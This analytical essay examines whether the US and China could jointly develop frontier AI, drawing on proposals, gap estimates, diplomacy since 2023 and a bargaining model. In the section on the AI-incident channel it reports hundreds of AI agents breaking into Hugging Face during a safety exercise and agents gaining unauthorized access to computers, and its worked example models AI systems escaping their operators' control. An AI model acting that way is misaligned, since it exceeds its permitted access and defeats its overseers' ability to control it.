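# Would rival states develop frontier AI together? The political feasibility of a joint project

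## What pooling frontier AI would mean

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the work of building them. Private companies, nearly all in the United States and China, do most of that work today. The American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google produce the leading models, and Chinese firms such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba follow some months behind. Over the past several years, a number of researchers have proposed that rival states build such systems in one joint project, often modeled on CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory. No such project exists. Bostrom (2025) observed in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that no international organization runs any frontier AI effort and that, as far as the public knows, no national government does either.

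Fear of a race drives many of the proposals. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, argue that a country might not survive a war against a rival with overwhelming AI-powered weapons, that a country falling behind has reason to attack before the gap becomes permanent, and that both will skimp on safety as they race. Even if all of that is true, the governments might still never agree to a joint project, because rivals have passed up many deals that would have benefited them both.

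### Compute, weights and pooling

Sharing frontier AI means sharing two very different things. The first is compute, the specialized chips and data centers that train and run AI models. Compute is physical, expensive and hard to hide. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, took about 2×10²⁵ arithmetic operations, 10,000 times as many as GPT-2. He estimates that another jump of that size by 2030 would need tens of millions of top-end chips and 5 gigawatts of electricity, the demand of a city of a million people. At many steps of the supply chain for these chips, only one to three companies in the world can do the work.

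The other thing to pool is the model weights, the hundreds of billions or trillions of numbers that a model learns in training and that determine what it does. They are a computer file, so whoever copies them has the model, and the original owner still has it too. Goldstein and Salib base their whole argument on this property, since it means that a leader could let a rival catch up in an afternoon at almost no cost. It also makes theft attractive. But weights are of little use to a country that lacks the chips to run them at scale.

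Pooling means that rival states develop frontier AI in one project and share both control of the project and its results. Each state therefore needs a say in what the project trains next, since otherwise it is only a customer for the finished model. It also needs access to the weights and chips to run them on, since a seat on the board doesn't by itself let it use the model.

### What falls short of pooling

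Suppose Washington and Beijing set up a hotline for AI accidents, and their government laboratories agree on common methods for testing whether a model can help somebody attack a power grid. This cooperation might prevent a war, but it would not be pooling, because each country would still decide alone what to train, use its own chips, and keep the weights to itself. If the cooperation ended, each country would lose a phone line and a common test manual, whereas the end of a joint project might leave it without its best model.

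Friendly governments already share tests in this way. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) jointly examined Kimi K3, a new model from Moonshot AI, and published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Both governments learned how well the model could break into computers, but neither gained a share in building anything.

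Treaty limits on separate programs go much further than information exchange but still stop short of joint development. The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that regards smarter-than-human AI as a likely cause of human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China ban every training run above 10²⁴ operations, a ceiling that DeepSeek's R1 model had already exceeded about fourfold. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Any cluster of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, about $500,000 worth in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored facility. The two governments would run this intrusive system together, but they would be jointly restricting AI development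 rather than building AI together.

In an allied project, states would build frontier AI together, but they would not be rivals. Belfield proposes a partnership between the US government, its allies and Western companies. His precedent is the F-35 fighter program, in which a partner country's tier determines how much technology it receives and how early. He dismisses a joint US-China project as "neither feasible nor desirable", because frontier AI has far more military use than particle physics and the risk of espionage is very high. He prefers an allied project but ranks it as less feasible than a private or national one.

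Two other arrangements resemble pooling but fall short of it. Bostrom proposes that foreign governments, including strategic rivals, buy shares in an American AI company, perhaps up to 20 percent for any one country. They would get a share of the profits and some votes, but the company would stay under American law and the US government would keep the power to halt its work. Chinese companies, meanwhile, already publish the weights of many of their best models for anyone to download. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that since January 2026 the best models with published weights have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. American firms can therefore run near-frontier Chinese models on their own machines, but they have no say in how Chinese companies develop the next ones.

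### Three proposals

Goldstein and Salib come closest to proposing full pooling. They would merge a leading American laboratory with a leading Chinese one (they suggest OpenAI and DeepSeek, under the name OpenSeek), and both governments would put their AI investment into the merged laboratory. It would train one base model and adapt it into two national versions to suit each country's politics. The two countries would split the compute for running the models about equally.

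They arrive at a joint laboratory by ruling out two alternatives. Disarmament, the remedy for nuclear races, saves money when countries give up missiles, but giving up AI would mean losing advances in medicine, science and growth. A mutual promise to hand over each new model would require little sacrifice, but neither side could trust it, because the other might secretly build something better and share an inferior version. A joint laboratory avoids this problem as long as it stays the best in the world, since each country then knows that it has the frontier model. The design depends heavily on that condition. If one partner could secretly run a better program, the laboratory's models would become the inferior version, and neither country could trust that it had the best.

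In *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), published by the research group Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill starts from what the US government might accept. He models an allied project on Intelsat, the international organization that set up the first global communications satellite network. The project would aim to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. Its founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries important to chip production: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would stop all frontier training outside the project, and the United States would hold a majority of the votes.

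MacAskill leaves China off the list of founders because he presumes that the United States would refuse to include it. He would encourage China to join later, and he leaves Taiwan off the list to make that easier. He expects trouble even among allies, so the plan includes two safeguards to stop Washington from taking the whole project for itself once it has succeeded. Half of the data centers would be in the United States, but the leaders of every founding member would have access to switches that could shut them down. If the technology allows it, the founders would also encrypt the weights and divide them among themselves, so that unlocking them would require two-thirds of the founders. MacAskill only tentatively calls the plan feasible, and Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes most of the work behind it as a line of research that the group does not currently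 plan to pursue.

The remaining proposal reverses the order, with the rivals stopping first and pooling afterwards. Scher and colleagues list several conditions that might have to hold before governments lift their halt, including a globally monitored development project that proceeds with caution, but they say little more about it. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, grades this idea against the other ways of ending a halt. A global project scores high on verifiability, since everyone can see whether it exists, and medium on accuracy, meaning how well the condition indicates whether the danger has passed. It scores low on precedent and on preserving national sovereignty.

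Finke also doubts that states would want a joint project. If it succeeded, it could become powerful relative to any single member, and creating such a body would be an odd goal for a government. If the treaty required a particular country to take part before the halt could end, that country could prolong the halt by staying out. His own recommendation omits the project. A new organization would propose conditions for relaxing the limits, the parties would have five years to agree on them, and a state could withdraw at four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances.

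### What would count as feasible

Belfield calls a project feasible if it has a sufficient chance of happening and would not be too difficult to accomplish. That definition is too loose to settle much. A stricter one has three tests. First, the leaders would sign, because each state prefers the deal to what it expects from continuing alone. Second, the people who can block the project at home would let it pass. These are the legislators who must ratify or fund it, the security agencies that guard the secrets, and the companies that own the models and chips. Third, the project would survive the first good chance to defect, for example when data centers in one member's territory have just finished training a model that would give a decisive advantage to whoever seized it.

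The proposals cover these tests very unevenly. MacAskill includes an American majority to help get the agreement signed, and shutdown switches and divided weights to address defection. Goldstein and Salib explain why both countries would be better off, but they do not discuss how to win the consent of Congress, the Chinese leadership or the merged companies. Finke is the most pessimistic about defection. He assumes that the parties to a halt would have no technical means of stopping each other's AI development, so a great power would keep its word mainly to protect its reputation.

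A joint project that is impossible now could become possible after a shock, such as a disaster that an AI system causes or a sudden leap in what these systems can do. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their treaty does not exist, and they want a text ready for when it does. MacAskill similarly thinks American leaders would be readier to join his plan if they expected AI progress to speed up explosively, but he thinks they probably won't expect this. Finke notes that President Kennedy reportedly put the odds of the Cuban missile crisis leading to nuclear war at at least one in three, and credits such beliefs with persuading states to admit nuclear inspectors.

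The claim that a joint project would be feasible after a shock is hard to disprove, because states' refusal to cooperate today doesn't count against it. The claim is meaningful only if we specify the shock and which test of feasibility it would help the project pass. Fear could plausibly get leaders to sign and quiet their opponents at home. It is much less clear that it would hold a project together years later, when the memory has faded and the models worth stealing are more capable.

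### The distance between the United States and China in 2026

How much each side would contribute to a joint project, and how much it would give away, depends on how far one is ahead of the other. Estimates of the gap between their models range from almost nothing to about nine months.

The longest series comes from Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index. From 2023 to December 2025, every model at the top of that index was American, and Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. CAISI (2026) then tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and placed it about eight months behind. The agency uses test results to estimate each model's ability and each question's difficulty, assuming that a model is more likely to answer correctly the higher its ability is relative to the question's difficulty.

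DeepSeek's own figures for V4 Pro imply a lag of about two months, compared with CAISI's estimate of eight. Much of the difference comes from the choice of tests. On a well-known set of graduate-level science questions, V4 Pro scored 90 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96. On an unpublished programming test that CAISI built, they scored 44 and 78. CAISI's estimate is more trustworthy because it committed to its tests before seeing the results, whereas DeepSeek chose which tests to report. However, CAISI is an agency of one of the two competing countries.

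The claim that the lead has vanished rests mostly on a different kind of measurement. According to Business Today (2026), Stanford University's annual AI Index reported that the gap "has effectively closed", with the best American model only 2.7 percent ahead in March. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) traces that figure to Arena, a site where users compare two answers and pick the one they prefer. The American model scored 1,503 points and the Chinese model 1,464. Arena's ratings, like chess ratings, have an arbitrary zero point, so a percentage difference between them means very little. A 39-point difference implies that users would prefer the American model about 56 percent of the time. That margin is narrow, but it measures which answers people like, and ordinary questions may not reveal which model could run a week-long research task.

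The two kinds of evidence conflicted on Kimi K3. The day after the model's release in July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten the top American models in Arena's tests of front-end coding. A week later, the joint British and American assessment found that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. In tests on 41 real flaws in browser software, it never gained full control of the target, while the strongest models did so about 20 times.

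Observers also disagree about whether the gap between Chinese and American models is narrowing or widening. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, quotes UK AISI as finding that leading Chinese open models matched the hacking skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, put the gap in October at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. By late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned of a lag of up to nine months as American export controls and a crackdown on copying took hold. A fair reading of the tests that measure the gap in time is four to eight months. All of these comparisons exclude models that companies keep in-house, because outsiders can't test them.

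The two governments may also be pursuing somewhat different goals. Kyle Chan testified to a US House of Representatives committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers aim to spread AI through factories, hospitals and public services, and that AGI is not their goal.

The American lead is far larger in compute. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts American AI computing power at roughly 16 times China's, and the gap in models at only six and a half months. Heffernan attributes the same multiple to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, but applies it to training compute alone, so it is unclear exactly what the number measures. The United States also leads in spending, but by a smaller ratio. Heffernan cites a Goldman Sachs projection that the big American cloud companies will spend $764 billion in 2026 and the Chinese ones about $102 billion.

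Heffernan reports a think tank's calculation that a sixteenfold advantage should give a lead of about 13 months, rather than half a year, and that Chinese companies recover roughly half of that lead through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic has accused Moonshot AI and others of doing this on an industrial scale. The Chinese embassy calls the accusations against Moonshot entirely unfounded. If the calculation is right, the present gap in models understates the American position, and the gap would widen if American companies managed to stop the copying.

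On these compute figures, an equal split of all American and Chinese compute would transfer nearly half of the US stock to China. If the United States had 16 units and China one, each would end up with eight and a half, and China's stock would have grown more than eightfold. Goldstein and Salib propose dividing only the compute that runs the joint models, so the transfer would be smaller, but it would still go from the United States to China.

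## What Washington and Beijing have offered and refused since 2023

Neither government has publicly proposed sharing compute with the other or pooling AI development in any other way. Most of their agreements since 2023 involve only talk, meaning exchanges of views, warnings or test methods that leave each side free to build what it likes. A smaller number involve restraint, meaning a promise not to do something with AI. The table sorts the main agreements, including two for which the evidence is statements by American officials.

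| Date | What the two governments agreed | Kind | How firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | To study the risks of frontier AI together (Bletchley Declaration) | Talk | Signed, not binding |
| May 2024 | To meet in Geneva for government talks on AI | Talk | No joint statement |
| November 2024 | To keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control | Restraint | Published by both sides |
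| September 2026 | To hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits | Talk | Published by both sides |
| September 2026 | To open a channel for reporting AI incidents | Talk | Published by both sides, workings still undecided |
| November 2026 | To involve humans in major military decisions | Restraint | Spoken only, described by the US Treasury Secretary |
| November 2026 | To set up "joint guardrails" on AI | Restraint | Announced by President Trump, without details |

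Nothing on the list is pooling.

### Talk

Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration there warning that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the dangers but left each country to write its own policies. On the second day, a smaller group of governments, which did not include China, agreed with the leading companies to test new models before release.

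In 2024 each country sponsored a resolution at the UN General Assembly, the American one on safe and trustworthy AI and the Chinese one on helping poorer countries build up their AI capacity. Each supported the other's resolution, and neither resolution was binding. The two governments also held direct talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, which Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed to the previous autumn. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their AI industry. They issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office.

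AI returned to the agenda in 2026, when Trump and Xi planned to meet four times. In May, Trump made the first visit to Beijing by an American president since 2017. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) opens with an agreement to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability" and to support each other as hosts of that year's summits. For AI, the visit mattered mostly as preparation. A commentary from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai credited it with moving AI into a more pragmatic framework for strategic dialogue. *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a DigiChina forum run from Stanford University, was more guarded about the promise of the new channels for consultation.

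Xi came to Washington in late September. Before the summit, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is". The White House then announced a "US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, along with a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, though researchers usually reserve it for systems far smarter than people. China's foreign ministry confirmed both the dialogue and the channel, as Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reported, and said that it respected the American wording. Days later, however, its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, still called the talks the "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue".

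The incident channel is the most practical of these agreements, but it is not ready to use. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that both governments would first have to make their own AI companies report serious incidents, then agree on how serious an incident must be before one side warns the other. Triolo thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent, a system that acts on its own over many steps, gaining unauthorized access to computers in the other country. This happened between organizations in July 2026, when nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise.

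Kyle Chan, now at the Brookings Institution, expected the two sides to concentrate on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson said that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly. These steps could help prevent an accidental war, but the experts did not expect the two governments to discuss technological cooperation. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said that the September results might already be close to the most the relationship can bear, because the United States is ahead and China is near enough to believe it can catch up.

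The American agenda widened a little before the next summit. In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before their release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also reports his warning that both should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. This is progress since Bletchley, where China was not part of the agreement on testing, but the offer is modest because neither side would have to show the other its models or even its test results.

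Bessent had earlier suggested that the talks could cover the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups and responses to AI agents that nobody can control. The September agreement set the next exchange for November, and observers expected it around the summit in Shenzhen. By late November, neither government appeared to have announced that the exchange had taken place.

### Restraint

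Biden and Xi made the clearest promise of restraint in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise required little of either side, since neither had announced any plan to let AI decide on a nuclear launch and the statement included no way to verify compliance. But both governments published it, so either would suffer some diplomatic damage if it openly went back on it.

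Trump and Xi seem to have gone further in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during the summit of APEC, a forum of 21 Pacific economies. How much further is unclear, because Bessent described their agreement in two ways. In a television interview reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Under the second, narrower version, a general could approve an operation once and then leave AI to choose every target.

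No official text settles which version the leaders meant. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found that the understanding was missing from every written statement released after the talks. Yet that same day in Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and President Putin of Russia published a joint declaration that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", with a promise of dialogue on reducing nuclear risks.

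The White House does not appear to have published its own account of the meeting between Trump and Xi. According to the Chinese account, carried by Global Times (2026), Xi called on both countries to strengthen "communication and coordination" against AI's safety risks and to keep AI under human control. The Chinese foreign ministry also said Trump called for cooperation on super intelligence, but EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that the ministry's account describes no specific mechanism.

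The Trump administration has been much clearer about what it refuses. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, signed a statement calling for AI that is open, inclusive and safe, but the United States and Britain declined. The statement was not binding, so the administration was rejecting its policy direction rather than any particular duty. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. That September, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance" of AI.

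The US position has barely changed since. When the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, the United States sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, who spoke about AI adoption and economic growth. At the APEC summit in Shenzhen, Trump told leaders that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI", according to Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026).

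One day later, Trump announced at the White House that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. Despite the apparent reversal, the two statements are compatible if the key word in the first was "globalist". Trump objects to rules written by an international body in which the United States is one voice among many. He seems willing to consider rules that he and Xi, "the two of us" in his words, work out together.

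KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that nobody has explained what the guardrails would look like, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. Trump had been reluctant to add any in September. He was facing criticism over technology outages in the United States when he made the announcement, so the announcement may partly have been a message to voters.

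The next chance to settle the details is the G20 summit of large economies in Miami in mid-December, where Trump and Xi plan to meet for the fourth time this year. Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, reported in July that the United States had hollowed out the G20's own agenda and was treating the summit mainly as a setting for that meeting. That leaves time for AI, but trade is more urgent. The two governments still have to finish cutting tariffs on about $30 billion of goods in each direction, and their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. George Chen, a consultant who attended the Shenzhen gathering, told Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chips and that both sides might want to start with something easy.

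### Pooling

Trump has explicitly rejected pooling AI work with China. On 26 September, the day after Xi's visit ended, he told reporters, "I would rather not integrate because we're leading by a lot". He added, "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other". Reuters' *Trump says he does not want to 'integrate' with China on AI* (2026) also quotes him as saying that the Chinese wanted "to stop our progress".

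By Trump's account, Xi wanted the United States to slow down, which is different from asking for a share in American AI. Trump rejected an arrangement that no Chinese official is publicly known to have proposed.

He gave the size of the American lead as his reason, rather than arguing that China steals secrets or that a democracy should not build such a technology with a one-party state. Taken literally, this narrow objection would disappear if the lead did. A few remarks to reporters are limited evidence, but they are the most direct answer that any serving leader has given to the question.

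After Shenzhen, Bessent gave a further reason for American laboratories to stay ahead, arguing that their lead is the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. If Bessent, who speaks for the dialogue, believes this, he will think that sharing frontier models with China reduces safety, even if he finds the incident channel useful. The administration acted on the same view when it tightened Chinese access to advanced chips three days before the summit.

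Some Chinese experts accept the same division between managing risks together and developing AI together. Liu Chong, of a think tank tied to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, has argued that the two countries can cooperate on AI safety without sharing model weights or core technologies. His view is not official policy, but a scholar in his position is unlikely to stray far from what the security services will tolerate. This approach makes cooperation easier for both governments to accept because it avoids the sharing that each fears most. But it also rules out a joint project, since members who withheld their weights and core technologies from each other would have nothing to develop together.

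Cui Fan, an economist in Beijing, described the American position in similar terms after Shenzhen. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reports his view that Washington wants to manage risks jointly with China while keeping its own technological advantage. China may resent the United States keeping that advantage, but Liu's article suggests that it could tolerate joint risk management.

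Neither country's published strategy points toward a joint project. On 23 July 2025 the White House released *America's AI Action Plan*, whose goal is unchallenged technological dominance. It proposes selling complete packages of American chips, models and software to allies, and countering Chinese influence in the international bodies that govern AI. Three days later China released its *Global AI Governance Action Plan*, which calls for wider cooperation on infrastructure, standards and open-source software, with the UN as the main channel.

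The United States has since built a group of partners under the name Pax Silica, which works to secure supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. It had 24 signatories by the summer of 2026 (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). On 15 November the United States and nine partners, including Britain, Japan and India, signed a further declaration on protecting sensitive technologies, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. The partners get a more secure supply of chips and other inputs but no role in developing American frontier models, so none of this amounts to an allied project.

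### China's proposed organization

Chinese leaders sound much more open to sharing. When Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July 2025, he warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. Xi took the idea to the APEC leaders in South Korea that autumn, after Trump had flown home, and said it could make AI a "public good for the international community". Newsmax's *China's Xi Uses APEC to Challenge US on AI, Trade* (2025) reports that Xi thought the organization could set governance rules as well as encourage cooperation.

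In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the proposed organization. Asia Times (2026) reports 28 partners, mostly in the Global South, presumably because it leaves out China. Chinese officials say they are speeding up the work, with Shanghai as the tentative headquarters, and describe the organization as a platform for cooperation on innovation.

In its public descriptions of the organization, China promises members nothing that would count as pooling, such as a vote on Alibaba's next model or common control of a Chinese data center. China does offer some sharing elsewhere, though without shared control. Chinese companies publish model weights, and in July 2026 a Chinese research institute invited organizations around the world to pool their methods and resources for testing AI.

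Handing the subject to the UN's existing bodies would not create shared control either. Guo said in September that the UN should have the central role in AI governance, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. But the Global Dialogue in Geneva is a forum for discussion, and its mandate so far covers only one more session. The UN's scientific panel on AI made no policy recommendations in its first report because its chairs feared that recommendations would politicize the evidence. To run a laboratory, the UN would need a new body with money, chips and the consent of the countries that own them, and China has not published a plan for such a body.

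There is decent evidence that China is sincere about global governance. Xi launched his *Global AI Governance Initiative* in October 2023, before the Bletchley summit, and Chinese officials have repeated its main points to two American administrations. China signed the Paris statement when the United States would not, and it has taken its proposed organization from a speech to a signed agreement within a year. There is also demand for what it offers. In consultations before the Geneva dialogue, governments ranked help with building their own AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first.

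Skeptics point out that China gives up very little by taking these positions. According to the UN panel, the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15 percent, so a global limit on frontier training would restrict the United States more. The choice of Shanghai for the headquarters is also somewhat at odds with the call for UN leadership, and Tanner and colleagues see the organization as part of a Chinese effort to build an alternative set of institutions. On this reading, China wants to lead the countries that the United States has neglected and to constrain its rival, which is roughly what Trump told reporters in September.

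A country that is behind can sincerely want global rules and also see that they would help it catch up. The evidence supports the claim that China wants a larger voice in governing AI and wider access to the technology, but it doesn't show that China would let foreigners share control of its laboratories. An offer that required China to make a concession, such as letting foreign inspectors into its data centers or accepting binding limits on what its companies train, would be more convincing. Beijing hasn't publicly made such an offer, and Washington hasn't publicly asked for one.

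## Why a leading state would or would not share its lead

Trump said he refused to "integrate" AI work with China because the United States is ahead. A country that expects to win seems to gain little by helping its rival catch up, but it can still lose the race, lose control of the systems it builds, or be attacked before it finishes. Whether it should share its lead depends on how likely these outcomes are and whether the rival would keep an agreement.

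### How states judge a deal

A state compares any offer with its outside option, which is what it can expect if it refuses and goes on alone. The leading state has the better outside option, so it will demand more.

A leading state may also care about relative gains, or how much it gains compared with its rival. Suppose a joint project would make the United States twice as rich and China three times as rich. The political scientist Joseph Grieco argued in 1988 that states often turn down deals like this because a partner may later become an enemy. In 1991 Robert Powell showed that states can behave this way even if each cares only about its own welfare. The gap matters if the state that gained more could use its advantage to attack or coerce the other without unacceptable losses, but much less if war would be too destructive to consider.

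Two states may fail to make a deal that both prefer. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, describes a commitment problem as a situation in which at least one side would later have reason to break the deal, and no authority could stop it. He compares it to two gunslingers who both prefer peace to a fight, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. In trade, a country that cheats this year can expect retaliation next year, which helps keep partners honest. The threat of retaliation doesn't protect a gunslinger in the same way, because he can't retaliate once he is dead.

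### The case for keeping the lead

The strongest reason to keep a lead is the belief that the first country to build AI far smarter than people could dominate every other country. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that this would require AI to improve in a sudden leap, since rivals could keep pace with gradual progress. It would also require AI to defeat nuclear deterrence, because a country that can still destroy American cities can resist American domination.

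Fearon doubts that AI could overcome nuclear deterrence. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he points out that a disarming strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers and bombers at the same time, and that nobody could rehearse it under real conditions. Even a perfect missile shield wouldn't stop someone from smuggling in a bomb. North Korea has 7 percent of the population of the United States, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. If Fearon is right, a country could lose the AI race without risking conquest, and the leading state would give up less by sharing. But as Karl Mueller argues in another chapter, political leaders will act on what they believe AI can do. A president who expects AI to produce a decisive weapon will guard the lead even if that expectation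 is wrong.

The case for keeping the lead also assumes that the leader can keep it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think it implausible that any country could protect its AI secrets from a rival superpower. They write that a single undisclosed flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most companies' AI projects. At most American AI companies, Chinese nationals make up at least a tenth of the researchers, and removing them would drive talent abroad. If China can steal the weights anyway, the United States gives up less by sharing them, but China also has less reason to accept conditions in exchange for them.

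Goldstein and Salib, whose proposal relies on AI models being free to copy, reply that the only sacrifice in making peace on AI is "giving up a shot at ruling the world". For people who want to keep the lead, that is a very large sacrifice. If the United States shared its model, it would lose nothing in absolute terms, since it could still use the model to cure the same diseases. But it would lose ground relative to China, which would now have the model too. The reply will therefore mostly persuade people who already think supremacy is unattainable or not worth having.

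### A worked example

Suppose the United States and China are in an AI race, and everything the winner would gain is worth 100 points. The numbers here are illustrative. The United States would win the race with probability 0.8. With probability *r*, the race ends in loss of control, meaning that AI systems act against their operators' intentions and nobody can stop them. In that case both countries get nothing. A joint project could be more careful, so it ends in loss of control with probability 0.05.

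If they race, the United States can expect 80 × (1 − *r*) points and China 20 × (1 − *r*). The joint project is worth 95 points, or 47.5 each if they split it equally. The United States therefore prefers an equal split to racing only if *r* is above about 41 percent.

Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the physicist Arthur Compton put the acceptable risk of the first atomic test igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. They fear that officials in an AI race might tolerate a risk of 10 percent or more. In the example, an American government would accept that much risk just by comparing its expected gains. If its chance of winning fell to 0.55, it would prefer an equal split only once *r* passed about 14 percent.

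The split need not be equal, though. If *r* is 20 percent, racing is worth 64 points to the United States and 16 to China. To do as well in the joint project, the United States needs at least 67 percent of the project's value and China at least 17 percent. Any split that gives the United States between 67 and 83 percent makes both better off. If *r* is only 2 percent, the shares they need add up to about 103 percent, so no split can satisfy both.

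| US chance of winning | Risk in a race (*r*) | Least the US would accept | Least China would accept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2% | 82.5% | 20.6% | 103.2% |
| 80% | 20% | 67.4% | 16.8% | 84.2% |
| 55% | 20% | 46.3% | 37.9% | 84.2% |
| 80% | 41% | 49.7% | 12.4% | 62.1% |

The American lead affects how the two countries would divide the project, but not whether a deal exists. Their total demand is (1 − *r*) / 0.95 whatever the odds, so there is a deal whenever the race is more dangerous than the joint project. By this logic, the large lead Trump has claimed is a reason to demand a larger share rather than to refuse to share at all. The larger share could consist of votes, compute or earlier access to new models, or China could make trade concessions in return. Fearon notes that such side payments usually let states divide what they are bargaining over.

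The thresholds depend heavily on how bad losing is. The example treats defeat and loss of control as equally bad for the loser. If the United States considered loss of control 100 points worse than defeat, it would accept an equal split once *r* passed about 21 percent. If nuclear deterrence guaranteed the loser 40 of the 100 points, the threshold would be about 15 percent.

A deal is harder to reach if each country also cares about how much its rival gains. If each counted every point its rival gained as half a point lost, then at *r* = 20 percent the United States would need 73 percent and China 22 percent, leaving only 5 percent to bargain over. If each counted a rival's point as a full point lost, no split would leave both better off, no matter how dangerous the race was.

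### How a deal on paper can fail

The example assumes that both countries agree on the odds. If the United States puts its chance of winning at 80 percent and China puts its own at 40 percent, their demands at *r* = 20 percent add up to 101 percent, so no split can satisfy both. Disagreement of this size is plausible because published estimates of the gap range from almost nothing to nine months. Fearon finds that private information can prevent rational states from reaching a deal, because each has an incentive to misrepresent its strength. For example, an AI power can claim to have an excellent unreleased model, and its rival can't check.

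Agreement on the odds would not be enough either. Suppose both countries accept the figures in the example, with *r* at 20 percent, and sign a contract that gives the United States 75 percent of the project and China 25 percent. American scientists bring their best models and methods. Chinese scientists learn from them, which raises China's chance of winning a renewed race from 20 to 50 percent.

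China could now expect 40 points from leaving, up from 16. That equals 42 percent of the joint project's value, so China can credibly threaten to leave unless its share rises from 25 to 42 percent. The United States would be left with at most 58 percent, less than the 67 percent it needed to join. If American officials foresee this, they won't sign, even though both countries would have been better off under the original contract. The deal would survive only if the race were more dangerous, with *r* above about 27 percent, whereas an enforceable contract would require only that *r* be above 5 percent.

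A country that shares its knowledge of how to train models with a joint project can't take that knowledge back, whereas it can stop contributing money and can sometimes switch off chips it has supplied. The United States faced the same problem in 1946, when it considered giving up its monopoly on atomic knowledge.

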